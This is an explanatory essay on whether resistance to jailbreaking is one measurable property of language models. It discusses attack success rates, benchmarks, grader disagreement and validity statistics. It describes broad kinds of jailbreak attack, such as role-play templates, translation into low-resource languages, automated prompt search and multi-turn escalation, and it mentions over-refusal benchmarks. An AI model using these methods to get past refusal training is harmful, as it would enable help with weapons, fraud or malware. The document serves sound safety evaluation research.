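# Is resistance to jailbreaking a single measurable property of a model?

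## What does a jailbreak score record?

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with weapons, fraud or malware. To test a model's resistance, researchers give it a set of harmful requests, usually disguised in some way. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a grader judges that the attack succeeded. The grader may be a person, a simple rule, a classifier or another language model. Readers take a low ASR to mean that the model is resistant.

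Developers and evaluators use jailbreak results to promote and compare models. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI began ranking models by the estimated cost of breaking them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, while an estimated $14,000 was not enough to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) listed among the most important facts about the launch that Astra was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, which its *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents as an aid to choosing a model. The index combines five evaluations into one number, and one of those evaluations tests whether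 refusals survive common adversarial techniques.

Each of these treats the score as a fact about the model, like the boiling point of a liquid, though even a boiling point depends on air pressure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers routinely use ASRs to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, and argue that the evidence often doesn't support the claim. To judge whether all these tests measure one property, resistance to jailbreaking, more or less well, we first need to know what goes into a single score.

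### Refusal training and the ways around it

Late in training, developers usually fine-tune a model on human preferences or examples of safe behaviour so that it refuses harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of defence, which changes the model itself, from defences around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. A commercial chatbot typically has both. A test run with the filters off measures the model alone, while one run with them on measures the model and filters together.

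Attacks come in a handful of broad kinds:

- A fixed template is a wrapper text, often a fictional scene or a role for the model to play, that takes any harmful request.
- Translation and restyling put the request into another language, a code, slang or an unusual format.
- Automated search lets an algorithm or a second language model try many versions of a prompt and keep the ones that come closest to working.
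- A multi-turn conversation approaches the harmful matter by degrees, with each message building on the last reply.
- Repeated sampling sends the same request again and again and relies on the randomness in the model's output to produce one compliant answer.

Many searches and conversations are adaptive, meaning the attack changes based on the tested model's responses, while a template stays the same.

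Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, divide about 34 published attacks more finely, into seven types, by the mechanism each mainly relies on. They add that two attacks with similar ASRs may exploit fundamentally different weaknesses. If so, equal scores need not mean that two tests found the same weakness.

### One score from start to finish

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models with published weights. They described their settings in enough detail for a reader to trace a score through every step that produced it. One example is the score for their persuasion attack on Llama 2-7B, an older model from Meta.

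The test used 50 harmful requests from a public set called AdvBench. A second language model rewrote each request once with each of five persuasion techniques, so the attempt budget (the number of responses an attacker may collect for one request before the result is recorded) was five. Llama 2 answered at a temperature of 0.8, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, with six other generation settings also fixed. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. An attack succeeded if the highest of the five scores was above 0.5. This happened for 11 of the 50 requests, an attack success rate (ASR) of 22%.

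The model is only one link in that chain. The researchers chose the requests, attack, budget, generation settings and grader, and a different team could reasonably have chosen otherwise. The model still clearly matters, since the same attack and grader gave 18 of 50 for Qwen3-8B, which ran at a slightly lower temperature, and 50 of 50 for Vicuna-7B.

The last link is the average. For n requests with at most K responses each, Nguyen and colleagues write the common form of the ASR as

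$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here q_i is the i-th request, y_it is the model's response to it on attempt t, and J is the grader's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. K_i is the number of attempts made on that request, which can be smaller than K because an attacker may stop after succeeding. The expression in brackets equals 1 if at least one response to the request passes the grader, and 0 otherwise.

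A toy example with five requests and up to three attempts at each shows how the formula works. A dash means the attacker had already succeeded and stopped.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the five requests count as successes, so the ASR is 60%. With a budget of two attempts it would be 40%, and with a single attempt 20%. Of the 12 individual responses, 3 pass, or 25%. If a stricter grader rejected the answer to request E as too vague to be useful, the ASR at three attempts would fall to 40%. If someone instead dropped A and C because no model could sensibly answer them, which does happen with carelessly written requests, the ASR would rise to 100%, even though the model's behaviour is the same in all these cases.

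Published scores also vary in form. Mazeika and colleagues define the ASR over attack prompts instead of requests, and take one response to each with the randomness switched off. For its multi-turn tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model avoids unsafe assistance across all n attempts, which for the toy set would be 40% at a budget of three. FAR.AI reports the estimated cost, in dollars, of using its own toolkit to find a single attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

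Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has a definite meaning only once someone has specified what counts as success, which population of requests the test represents, and under what conditions the attacker works. Two ASRs with different specifications estimate different quantities, so they are not directly comparable. They liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding more patients would make both figures more precise but would not improve the comparison.

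### Plain requests and attacks

Most of the material on this question comes from seven public benchmarks. Some contain only harmful requests in plain words, while others also include attacks.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, the oldest of these benchmarks. It is a list of 520 plain requests that a language model generated, and its quality is uneven. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of the requests ask for bomb-making instructions. That paper's benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 plain requests, chosen more carefully, to which users add their own attacks. It also has a grader that measures how useful an answer would be to the attacker.

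*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 plain requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and 8,800 variants made by rewriting each request in 20 ways, with changes of style, language, encoding or persuasive framing. A score on the plain requests measures ordinary refusal, while a score on the variants comes closer to measuring resistance to jailbreaking.

HarmBench pairs 510 harmful behaviours with a standard procedure for attacking models, and Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on the same topics, a public store of attack prompts and a leaderboard. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as search and email. It has 110 malicious tasks,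 or 440 with variants, run both plain and inside a template, and it scores whether the agent refused and how much of the task it completed.

Unlike the other benchmarks, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measures over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It contains 80,000 such generated requests, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic requests to identify models that answer everything. It contains no jailbreaks, but it helps to show whether a model with a low ASR resists them or also refuses many harmless requests.

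These sets overlap. About 18% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench come from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and a tenth of those in StrongREJECT also come from AdvBench. The benchmarks would therefore agree to some extent just because they share requests.

Models with the same good score on plain requests can differ widely under jailbreak attacks, though people often report such a score as jailbreak robustness. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B both complied with none of 50 plain requests, as judged by a language-model grader. Under an automated search that evolves its prompts over many generations, Llama 2 stayed at zero, but Qwen3-8B gave way on 23 of the 50. Fifty requests is a small sample, but a gap of 23 is hard to attribute to chance. Scores on plain requests can also mislead when the setting changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues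 found that many leading models of 2024 carried out plainly malicious agent tasks with no jailbreak at all, and suggest that refusal training for chat may not fully carry over to agents.

### The model or the procedure?

A jailbreak score can be read in two ways, which can be tested against the evidence. The first is that scores mostly reflect a property of the model. On this reading, test procedures differ and add noise, but Vicuna has little of the property, Llama 2 has more, and any competent test will detect it. The hundredfold spread in FAR.AI's prices fits this view well, because the prices came from running the same attacks under the same conditions.

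On the rival reading, scores mostly reflect the procedure used to produce them. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum response length can shift the ASR by up to 30% under a grader that looks for set phrases. The persuasion attack on Qwen3-8B scored 18 of 50, but would have scored 34 if the grader had searched for refusal phrases. The choice of variant within one family of attacks also matters, even with everything else held fixed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore argues that a single ASR is incomplete without the spread across variants.

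GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how hard it is to separate a model's resistance from the way it was tested. Sol is one of the two strongest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which rates safeguards, including filters and monitors. OpenAI tested Sol with production safeguards off. In OpenAI's system card, Sol refused a fixed set of attack prompts less often than its successor, Astra. OpenAI says this was expected, because attacker models had written those prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models. The choice of prompts therefore probably explains some of Astra's lead. But OpenAI also reports that Astra did better against adaptive, multi-turn attackers that it had kept out of training, and the choice of prompts doesn't explain that as easily.

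If scores mostly reflect the model, changing the attack, request set or grader should raise or lower all models' scores together and leave their ranking largely unchanged. The ranking, including which model looks safest, should change from test to test if scores mostly reflect the procedure.

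## What pattern of scores would show a single property?

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or honesty directly, so they infer them from tests. They call such a property a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to language models and contrasts a construct with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Resistance to jailbreaking, if it is a single property, is also a construct.

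The standard way to check whether several tests measure one construct comes from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), which requires two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means that a test does not agree too closely with tests of other constructs. Agreement here means correlation, a number from -1 to +1 for how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores.

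The discriminant half is easy to forget. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no higher than they correlated with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The data gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate property. A jailbreak benchmark could fail in the same way if it mostly tracked general capability.

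### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a "trait-method unit", because each score depends on both the trait and the method used to measure it. Differences between scores that come from the method are method variance. With only one trait and one method, nobody can tell these differences from differences in the trait. Campbell and Fiske therefore propose measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in a table.

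Suppose trait A is jailbreak resistance and trait B is readiness to answer harmless requests. Method 1 puts each request in a fixed template and uses a language model as the grader. Method 2 makes the request over a long conversation and uses human graders. Tests A1 and B1 use the same template and grader, with harmful requests in A1 and harmless ones in B1. Running all four tests (A1, A2, B1 and B2) on the same set of models, the model panel, might produce either of these patterns. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

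| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | Coherent property | Method-driven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Trait | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| B1 and B2 | Trait | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| A1 and B1 | Method | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| A2 and B2 | Method | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A1 and B2 | Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A2 and B1 | Neither | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements, of which the first concerns convergence and the rest discrimination:

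1. Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. They should correlate more strongly than tests that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than tests of different traits that share a method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are in use.

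The coherent column easily meets the first three requirements, since 0.70 is far above the other correlations that involve A1 or A2. In the method-driven column, the two tests of jailbreak resistance correlate at only 0.25. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, so this one could be chance. It is higher than 0.10 and 0.15, but A1 correlates much more strongly with B1, a test of something else, than with the other test of resistance, so the template and the grader seem to determine most of the score. The fourth requirement can't be checked here, because two traits have only one relationship between them. Adding a third trait, such as general capability, would give a pattern to compare.

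The table also shows roughly how much the method contributes. The correlation between A1 and B1, which share a method, differs from the correlation between A1 and B2, which don't, by 0.10 in the first column and 0.55 in the second.

A strong negative correlation would also be a problem. If models resisted jailbreaks simply by refusing nearly everything, A and B might correlate at -0.80, and A would measure little more than the reverse of B. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, therefore ignore the sign when they test whether a benchmark is labeled correctly. They also point out that public AI benchmarks don't fit the original design cleanly, because nobody built them to combine every trait with every method. Researchers using existing benchmarks must therefore work with an incomplete matrix.

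The whole matrix is needed because two jailbreak tests can correlate well with each other and just as well with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske give an example with 166 people, in which peer ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence and also at 0.46 with an objective measure of effort. Most of the matrices they collected had this kind of problem, and method variance usually exceeded trait variance.

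The choice of methods and models affects the result too. Campbell and Fiske place reliability, the agreement between two very similar measurements of a trait, at one end of a scale and validity, the agreement between two very different ones, at the other. Agreement between jailbreak benchmarks that share requests is closer to reliability than their separate names suggest. A narrow range of scores among the models lowers correlations. If every model in the panel has an ASR between 0% and 3%, even two good tests may hardly correlate. A panel that runs from Vicuna-7B to the strongest models of 2026 inflates correlations instead, since almost any two tests would agree on which models are the weakest and which are the strongest.

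When two methods of measuring a trait fail to converge, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations. Both methods may be inadequate, or one of them may measure some other trait. The trait may also not be a single property, and the behaviour may be specific to each test. A low correlation between two jailbreak tests doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

### When a change of test matters

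In this invented example, three graders judge the same responses from three models, and only one of the graders upsets the ranking.

| Model | Lenient grader | Strict grader | Phrase-matching grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| Q | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| R | 20% | 5% | 15% |

The strict grader lowers every model's score by 15 points. Statisticians call this a main effect, and it doesn't change the ranking. The phrase-matching grader lowers the scores of Q and R by 5 points but P's by 40, perhaps because P tends to apologise before it complies and the grader counts any apology as a refusal. This is an interaction between model and grader, and it makes P, the weakest model under the other two graders, look safer than Q.

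The score of model m under attack a, with grader g, on request r, can be written as

$$S_{magr} = c_{agr} + M_m + (MA)_{ma} + (MG)_{mg} + (MR)_{mr} + e_{magr}$$

The term c is the shift that all models share because the attack is powerful, the grader lenient or the request easy. M is the model's own effect, which is the same in every test. The next three terms are the interactions, which measure how much this attack, this grader and this request affect this model beyond their effect on models in general. The last term, e, is noise. When two models go through the same procedure, c is the same for both, so the difference between their scores depends only on the remaining terms: model + model×attack + model×grader + model×request + noise. For resistance to be a single property, the model term must be large compared with the three interactions.

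*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models. It treats an observed measurement as the sum of trait, method and random error. This formula has no separate term for a method that affects some models more than others, which is the term most needed for comparing models.

The equation also shows that tests can agree because they share attacks, graders or requests. Suppose that 40% of the variance in scores between models comes from the model term, 30% from model×attack, 15% from model×grader, 5% from model×request and 10% from noise. (These figures are invented too, and the calculation assumes that the parts vary independently.) Two tests with different attacks, graders and requests would correlate at 0.40. The correlation would rise to 0.55 if they shared a grader, to 0.85 if they also shared the attack,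 and to 0.90 if they shared the requests as well, although the model term would still supply only 40% of the variance. Researchers can estimate such shares with a generalizability study, which varies the parts of the procedure systematically.

Shifts are rarely equal in percentage points, since an ASR can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A grader that halved every ASR would take 30 points off P and 10 off R. In the equation, that difference is an interaction, but the ranking stays the same. The interactions that undermine the idea of a single property are irregular and large enough to change which model looks safer.

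### Correcting for noise

Noise makes the correlation between two tests lower than the correlation between the properties they measure. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that more observations alone don't remove this effect. For jailbreak tests, a larger panel of models makes the estimated correlation more precise but leaves it too low. More requests or repetitions for each model would help by making each score less noisy.

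The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a correction in 1904. It divides the observed correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Suppose two jailbreak tests correlate at 0.50 and have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80. Even if both tests measured exactly the same property, their expected correlation would be only about 0.75, the square root of the product of their reliabilities (0.56). Dividing 0.50 by 0.75 gives a corrected correlation of 0.67.

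The correction can help tell noisy tests from tests that really disagree. But Schumacker warns in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that it doesn't improve the tests themselves, that corrected and uncorrected correlations aren't directly comparable, and that the corrected figure is unsuitable for significance tests. The corrected figure can also exceed 1, in which case he advises reporting 1.0.

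Correcting for noise also doesn't remove the interactions. In the invented breakdown above, running the same test twice gives a reliability of 0.90, and two tests with nothing in common correlate at 0.40. The correction raises that correlation only to 0.44. Low reliability is a reason to run a longer test, but a corrected correlation of 0.44 means the tests order the models differently for reasons other than chance.

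### Two tests across models, or two models across prompts

Studies of jailbreaking report two kinds of correlation that are easy to confuse. One is between two tests across models. It uses one pair of scores per model and shows whether models that are weak on one test also tend to be weak on the other. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of this kind, +0.72 between AgentHarm and a measure of jailbreak safety, after controlling for two tests of knowledge. The other is between two models across prompts. It uses one pair of results per prompt and shows whether the same prompts tend to break both models.

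Two sets of prompts can disagree about which model is safer even when the models' compliance rates are highly correlated across prompts. Suppose that model X complies with four prompts 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and model Y 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. On a second set of four prompts, Y's rates are the same but each of X's is 20 percentage points higher. The two models' rates correlate perfectly within each set, but X looks safer on the first set and Y looks safer on the second.

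Some prompts work better than others on every model. This shared shift, c, produces a high correlation across prompts, which helps predict whether an attack found on one model will work on another. But c drops out of any ranking of models, so a high correlation doesn't show that resistance is a single property. A *low* correlation across prompts does count against a single property if noise doesn't explain it, because it means that the model×attack or model×request terms are large.

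### A property or a checklist?

"Resistance" may be a name for a collection of separate defences, whereas the argument so far assumes that it is something in the model that produces the scores. A model may have learned separately to recognise a harmful request in code, to recognise one framed as role-play, and to keep refusing in a long conversation. Developers can strengthen one of these defences without changing the others.

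*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes the two possibilities. In a reflective model, the construct causes the scores. For example, dominance makes people more likely to agree that they would make good military leaders and that they try to control others. In a formative model, the scores make up the construct. Socioeconomic status summarises income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases someone's status, not the other way round. The parts of a formative construct need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention another example, the Apgar score, which combines five distinct signs of a newborn's condition.

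If jailbreak tests correlate only weakly, a combined score can still be useful, but as a checklist total rather than a measure of one property. Someone has to choose the items on the checklist and their weights, and a good total gives little reason to expect the model to resist an attack that isn't on the list. Yet people who treat a low attack success rate as a fact about the model usually do expect it to carry over to other attacks. A common cause behind the scores would support that expectation, so the correlations matter even to someone who is happy with a combined score.

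Strong correlations don't prove a common cause. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fit a standard psychological test model perfectly. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list other arrangements that can link measures, such as partly overlapping processes or measures that influence one another directly. Scores could also correlate across language models because a developer that spends heavily on safety will probably strengthen many defences at once. This could happen even if nothing inside any one model connected its defences. Borsboom and colleagues similarly argue that a statistical model of the differences between people doesn't show how any one person produces an answer.

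A statistical summary of the scores also can't establish that they reflect a single property. A principal component is a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in a set of scores as possible. Borsboom (2006) notes that it is a formative summary, meaning that it is defined by the scores, so its existence is no evidence that an underlying property caused them. Factor analysis, which infers unobserved variables from the correlations between scores, does start from the reflective hypothesis that such variables cause the scores, but a good fit can't prove that hypothesis.

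### The average and the weakest point

Security engineers raise a different objection, that an average over attacks may be the wrong thing to measure because attackers don't pick their methods at random. Suppose four attacks each succeed 20% of the time on model P, while on model Q three never succeed and the fourth succeeds 60% of the time. Q has the better average, 15% to P's 20%, but an attacker who knows about the fourth attack would succeed three times as often on Q.

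For security decisions, the highest ASR is often the better number, but it covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and a new attack can raise it but never lower it. It also rests on a single result, so luck tends to push it up. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that neither benchmark averages nor the worst cases found by red teams measure what a system is disposed to do. Red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, sample a tiny region of possible situations, chosen for being extreme.

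The attack with the highest ASR may not be the most harmful one, either. If a model often gives in to requests for mild insults but rarely to requests about weapons, its ASR is highest on the less dangerous requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

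The choice between average and maximum matters less for the narrower question of whether resistance is one property. If the interactions were negligible, every attack would put the models in the same order, and the model with the best average would also have the lowest maximum. The two measures rank P and Q differently only because the fourth attack has such a different effect on Q. If averages and maxima ranked a whole panel of models differently, and noise didn't explain it, that would be evidence against a single property.

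### Ability or propensity

Resistance may be closer to a propensity, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way, than to an ability. Calling it a strength suggests an ability, such as skill at arithmetic, of which more is always better. Voudouris and colleagues say that capabilities show in how success varies with the demands of a task, and propensities in how behaviour varies with incentives. Jailbreaks seem to involve both. A request in an obscure code tests whether the model can recognise the harm, while a plea of urgency tests whether it gives in to a request it understands. Voudouris and colleagues use nearly the same example of a propensity, which is whether a system gives forbidden advice as the user's urgency, moral justification and apparent supervision change. A benchmark that mixes codes with pleas may therefore combine a capability and a propensity in one score.

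More of a propensity isn't always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give this idea a mathematical form. They start from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimates the difficulty of each test item and the standing of each test-taker together. In a common version, the chance of success rises steadily with ability. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

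$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant a sets how steep the curves are, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only when θ lies between the lower limit b_l and the upper limit b_u. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve disappears, leaving the ordinary ability model.

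The formula from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues fits refusals well, though their study didn't cover them. On a harmful request, a model can be too willing to help but hardly too cautious. A benchmark that contains only harmful requests therefore sets no upper limit on caution, and would make plain caution look like an ability. Adding harmless requests restores the limit, because a model that is too cautious fails them. This is a good reason to include a trait like B in the matrix.

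Resistance may still be measurable despite this. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion, and found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But anyone reporting such a measurement has to state exactly what was measured. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), uses system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation starts) to shift a model along a scale from -3 to +3. A score under one system prompt may therefore not hold under another.

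Voudouris and colleagues also object to relying on comparisons between systems at all. When researchers estimate difficulty and ability from test results alone, as IRT studies of AI usually do, a model's estimated ability can change because someone added a stronger model to the panel, even though the first model is unchanged. The objection applies to the matrix too, since its correlations depend on the panel. They can show whether tests agree about a given set of models, but not how much resistance any one model has.

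Voudouris and colleagues recommend varying the test conditions in measured steps, much as an engineer increases the force on a glass until it breaks. For jailbreaks, a tester would raise the pressure gradually and record how the probability of compliance changes, which gives a curve for each model instead of a single percentage. If resistance is one property, models should start to comply in roughly the same order whether the pressure comes from urgency, disguise or persistence.

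## How much of the score comes from the grader?

Two teams can collect identical responses from a model and still publish different attack success rates because they count different responses as successes. A sound ranking of models depends on the grader treating them all alike.

### What graders count as success

The simplest grader searches each response for a list of refusal phrases, such as apologies. It counts the jailbreak as successful if it finds none, even if the response is nonsense.

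Trained classifiers are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. The HarmBench classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the model's response as input and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Llama Guard, a moderation model, checks responses against a fixed list of risk categories, so it can miss harm outside the list.

A general language model can also grade if someone gives it written instructions. Some instructions ask only for a verdict. The StrongREJECT rubric, which produced the Llama 2 score traced earlier, combines a refusal check (r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise) with two marks from 1 to 5, s for how specific the answer is and c for how convincing. The score is

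$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and an answer given 3 for both marks scores 0.5. The published instructions tell the grader to choose the higher mark when unsure. Users also set their own passing score. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, whereas Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) required only a score above 0.25 in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. An answer that scores 0.5 fails in the first study and passes in the second.

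Newer graders break grading into parts. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first extracts the parts of the response that bear on the request, then judges whether they answer it completely.

Human labels are the usual standard for checking all of these graders, but human labellers also need a definition of success. Huang and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it was complete, clear and on topic. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, also counted partial compliance, and told their labellers to ignore whether the information was correct. The two groups measured different things and neither is wrong, but a grader that matched one set of labels perfectly would appear to make errors on the other.

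### Ranking attacks and ranking models

Nguyen and colleagues used three graders for their eight attacks on Llama 2, Qwen3 and Vicuna: a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The results differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and translates the answers back. Out of 150 requests, 50 to each model, this attack had 144 successes (96.0%) under the phrase list, 94 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 (2.7%) under the rubric. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase list and the classifier, and last under the rubric.

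Much of the gap comes from responses that merely translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found 31 of these. The phrase list passes them because they contain no refusal. The classifier passed 40 of the 50 responses, so it must have passed at least 21 of the translations.

The classifier could also be stricter than the rubric. On an attack that uses a science-fiction template, it found no successes, while the rubric found 56 in 150. Across all eight attacks, the rank correlation between the phrase list and the rubric is about -0.46, so attacks that score high under one tend to score low under the other. Nguyen and colleagues don't report this correlation, but it can be calculated from their table of scores. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes a milder case among multi-turn attacks. When a success had to satisfy three graders instead of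 only the original one, scores fell most for the attacks whose original graders were permissive.

The ranking of models was much more stable across graders. Nguyen and colleagues note that Vicuna has the highest overall ASR under every grader and that the models' overall order doesn't reverse. They don't give an average for each model, so the following averages over the eight attacks are calculated from their table.

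| Grader | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

All three graders put the models in the same order. An analysis of variance, also calculated from the published scores, roughly divides the variation in these nine averages by source. About 70% comes from some graders being more lenient than others with every model, 24% from differences between models that are consistent across graders, and 5% from individual graders being more lenient with particular models. Comparing models under a single grader removes the 70%, and about four fifths of the remaining variation comes from the consistent differences between models.

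Individual attacks don't always rank the models in the same order as the averages. Under the rubric, six of the eight attacks give the order in the table. Under the classifier, one attack, an automated search in which a second model refines the prompts, makes Llama 2 look the weakest of the three, at 60% compared with Vicuna's 44%.

Agreement on the order of three models is also weak evidence, because two graders that ordered them at random would agree one time in six. Vicuna was also easy to distinguish from the other two, since under the rubric it complied with 24% of the plain requests and they complied with none. When an attack produced several responses, the three procedures chose among them differently. Nobody has checked this version of the rubric grader against independent human labels.

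A grader can be useless for ranking attacks but still adequate for ranking models, provided that its mistakes don't depend on the model. The translation attack often produces the same odd kind of response whichever model is tested, so the phrase list's mistake raises all three models' scores. In the earlier equation for a score, this kind of mistake is part of the shared shift, which cancels when we compare two models but not when we compare two attacks.

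### Graders against human labels

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses from the HarmBench project. Three people labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of responses people called harmful that the grader also flagged. The last column isn't in Gao's paper but follows from its figures.

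| Grader | Precision | Recall | Share counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The classifier slightly overcounts harmful responses, while the three general language models miss between a third and nearly all of them. Gao used small models and one short, untuned prompt, so the table is better evidence about careless grading than about the best grading available.

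Huang and colleagues found an even wider spread with established graders. They ran 660 attack prompts on GPT-4o mini and removed the refusals, which are easy to grade. Human labellers counted 22% of the remaining 330 responses as successes. The published accuracy figures imply that a procedure built on Llama Guard counted none of these responses as successes, the StrongREJECT rubric 8%, the HarmBench classifier 35%, and the rubric from the JailbreakRadar benchmark 92%. The JailbreakRadar rubric accepts indirect and incomplete help, so part of the gap between its figure and the human one comes from a looser definition of success.

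*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more favourable results. Mu tested six graders on the same 330 responses and on 400 others from JailbreakQR, using the same version of Qwen3.8 for every grader that needed a language model. On the 400 JailbreakQR responses, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. Three people labelled each of those 400 responses, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so some of the graders' apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels.

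The two studies report very different results for StrongREJECT. On the same 330 responses, Huang and colleagues measured its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, at 37.5%, while Mu measured it at 85.0%. The main reason is probably that Huang and colleagues ran the rubric on GPT-4o mini. JADES's ranking also varied, from first in Mu's comparison to last of six graders when Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to grade 262 of the JailbreakQR responses, leaving out those that people had called partial successes. To identify a grader, a reader therefore needs to know which language model applied the rubric and where the pass mark was, as well as the rubric's name.

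How well a grader agrees with people also depends on which responses it is tested on. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports this agreement for several graders, after allowing for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The HarmBench grader scored 0.64 in one set of results and 0.80 in another, and a classifier called ShieldLM scored 0.34 and 0.57.

### Errors that depend on the model

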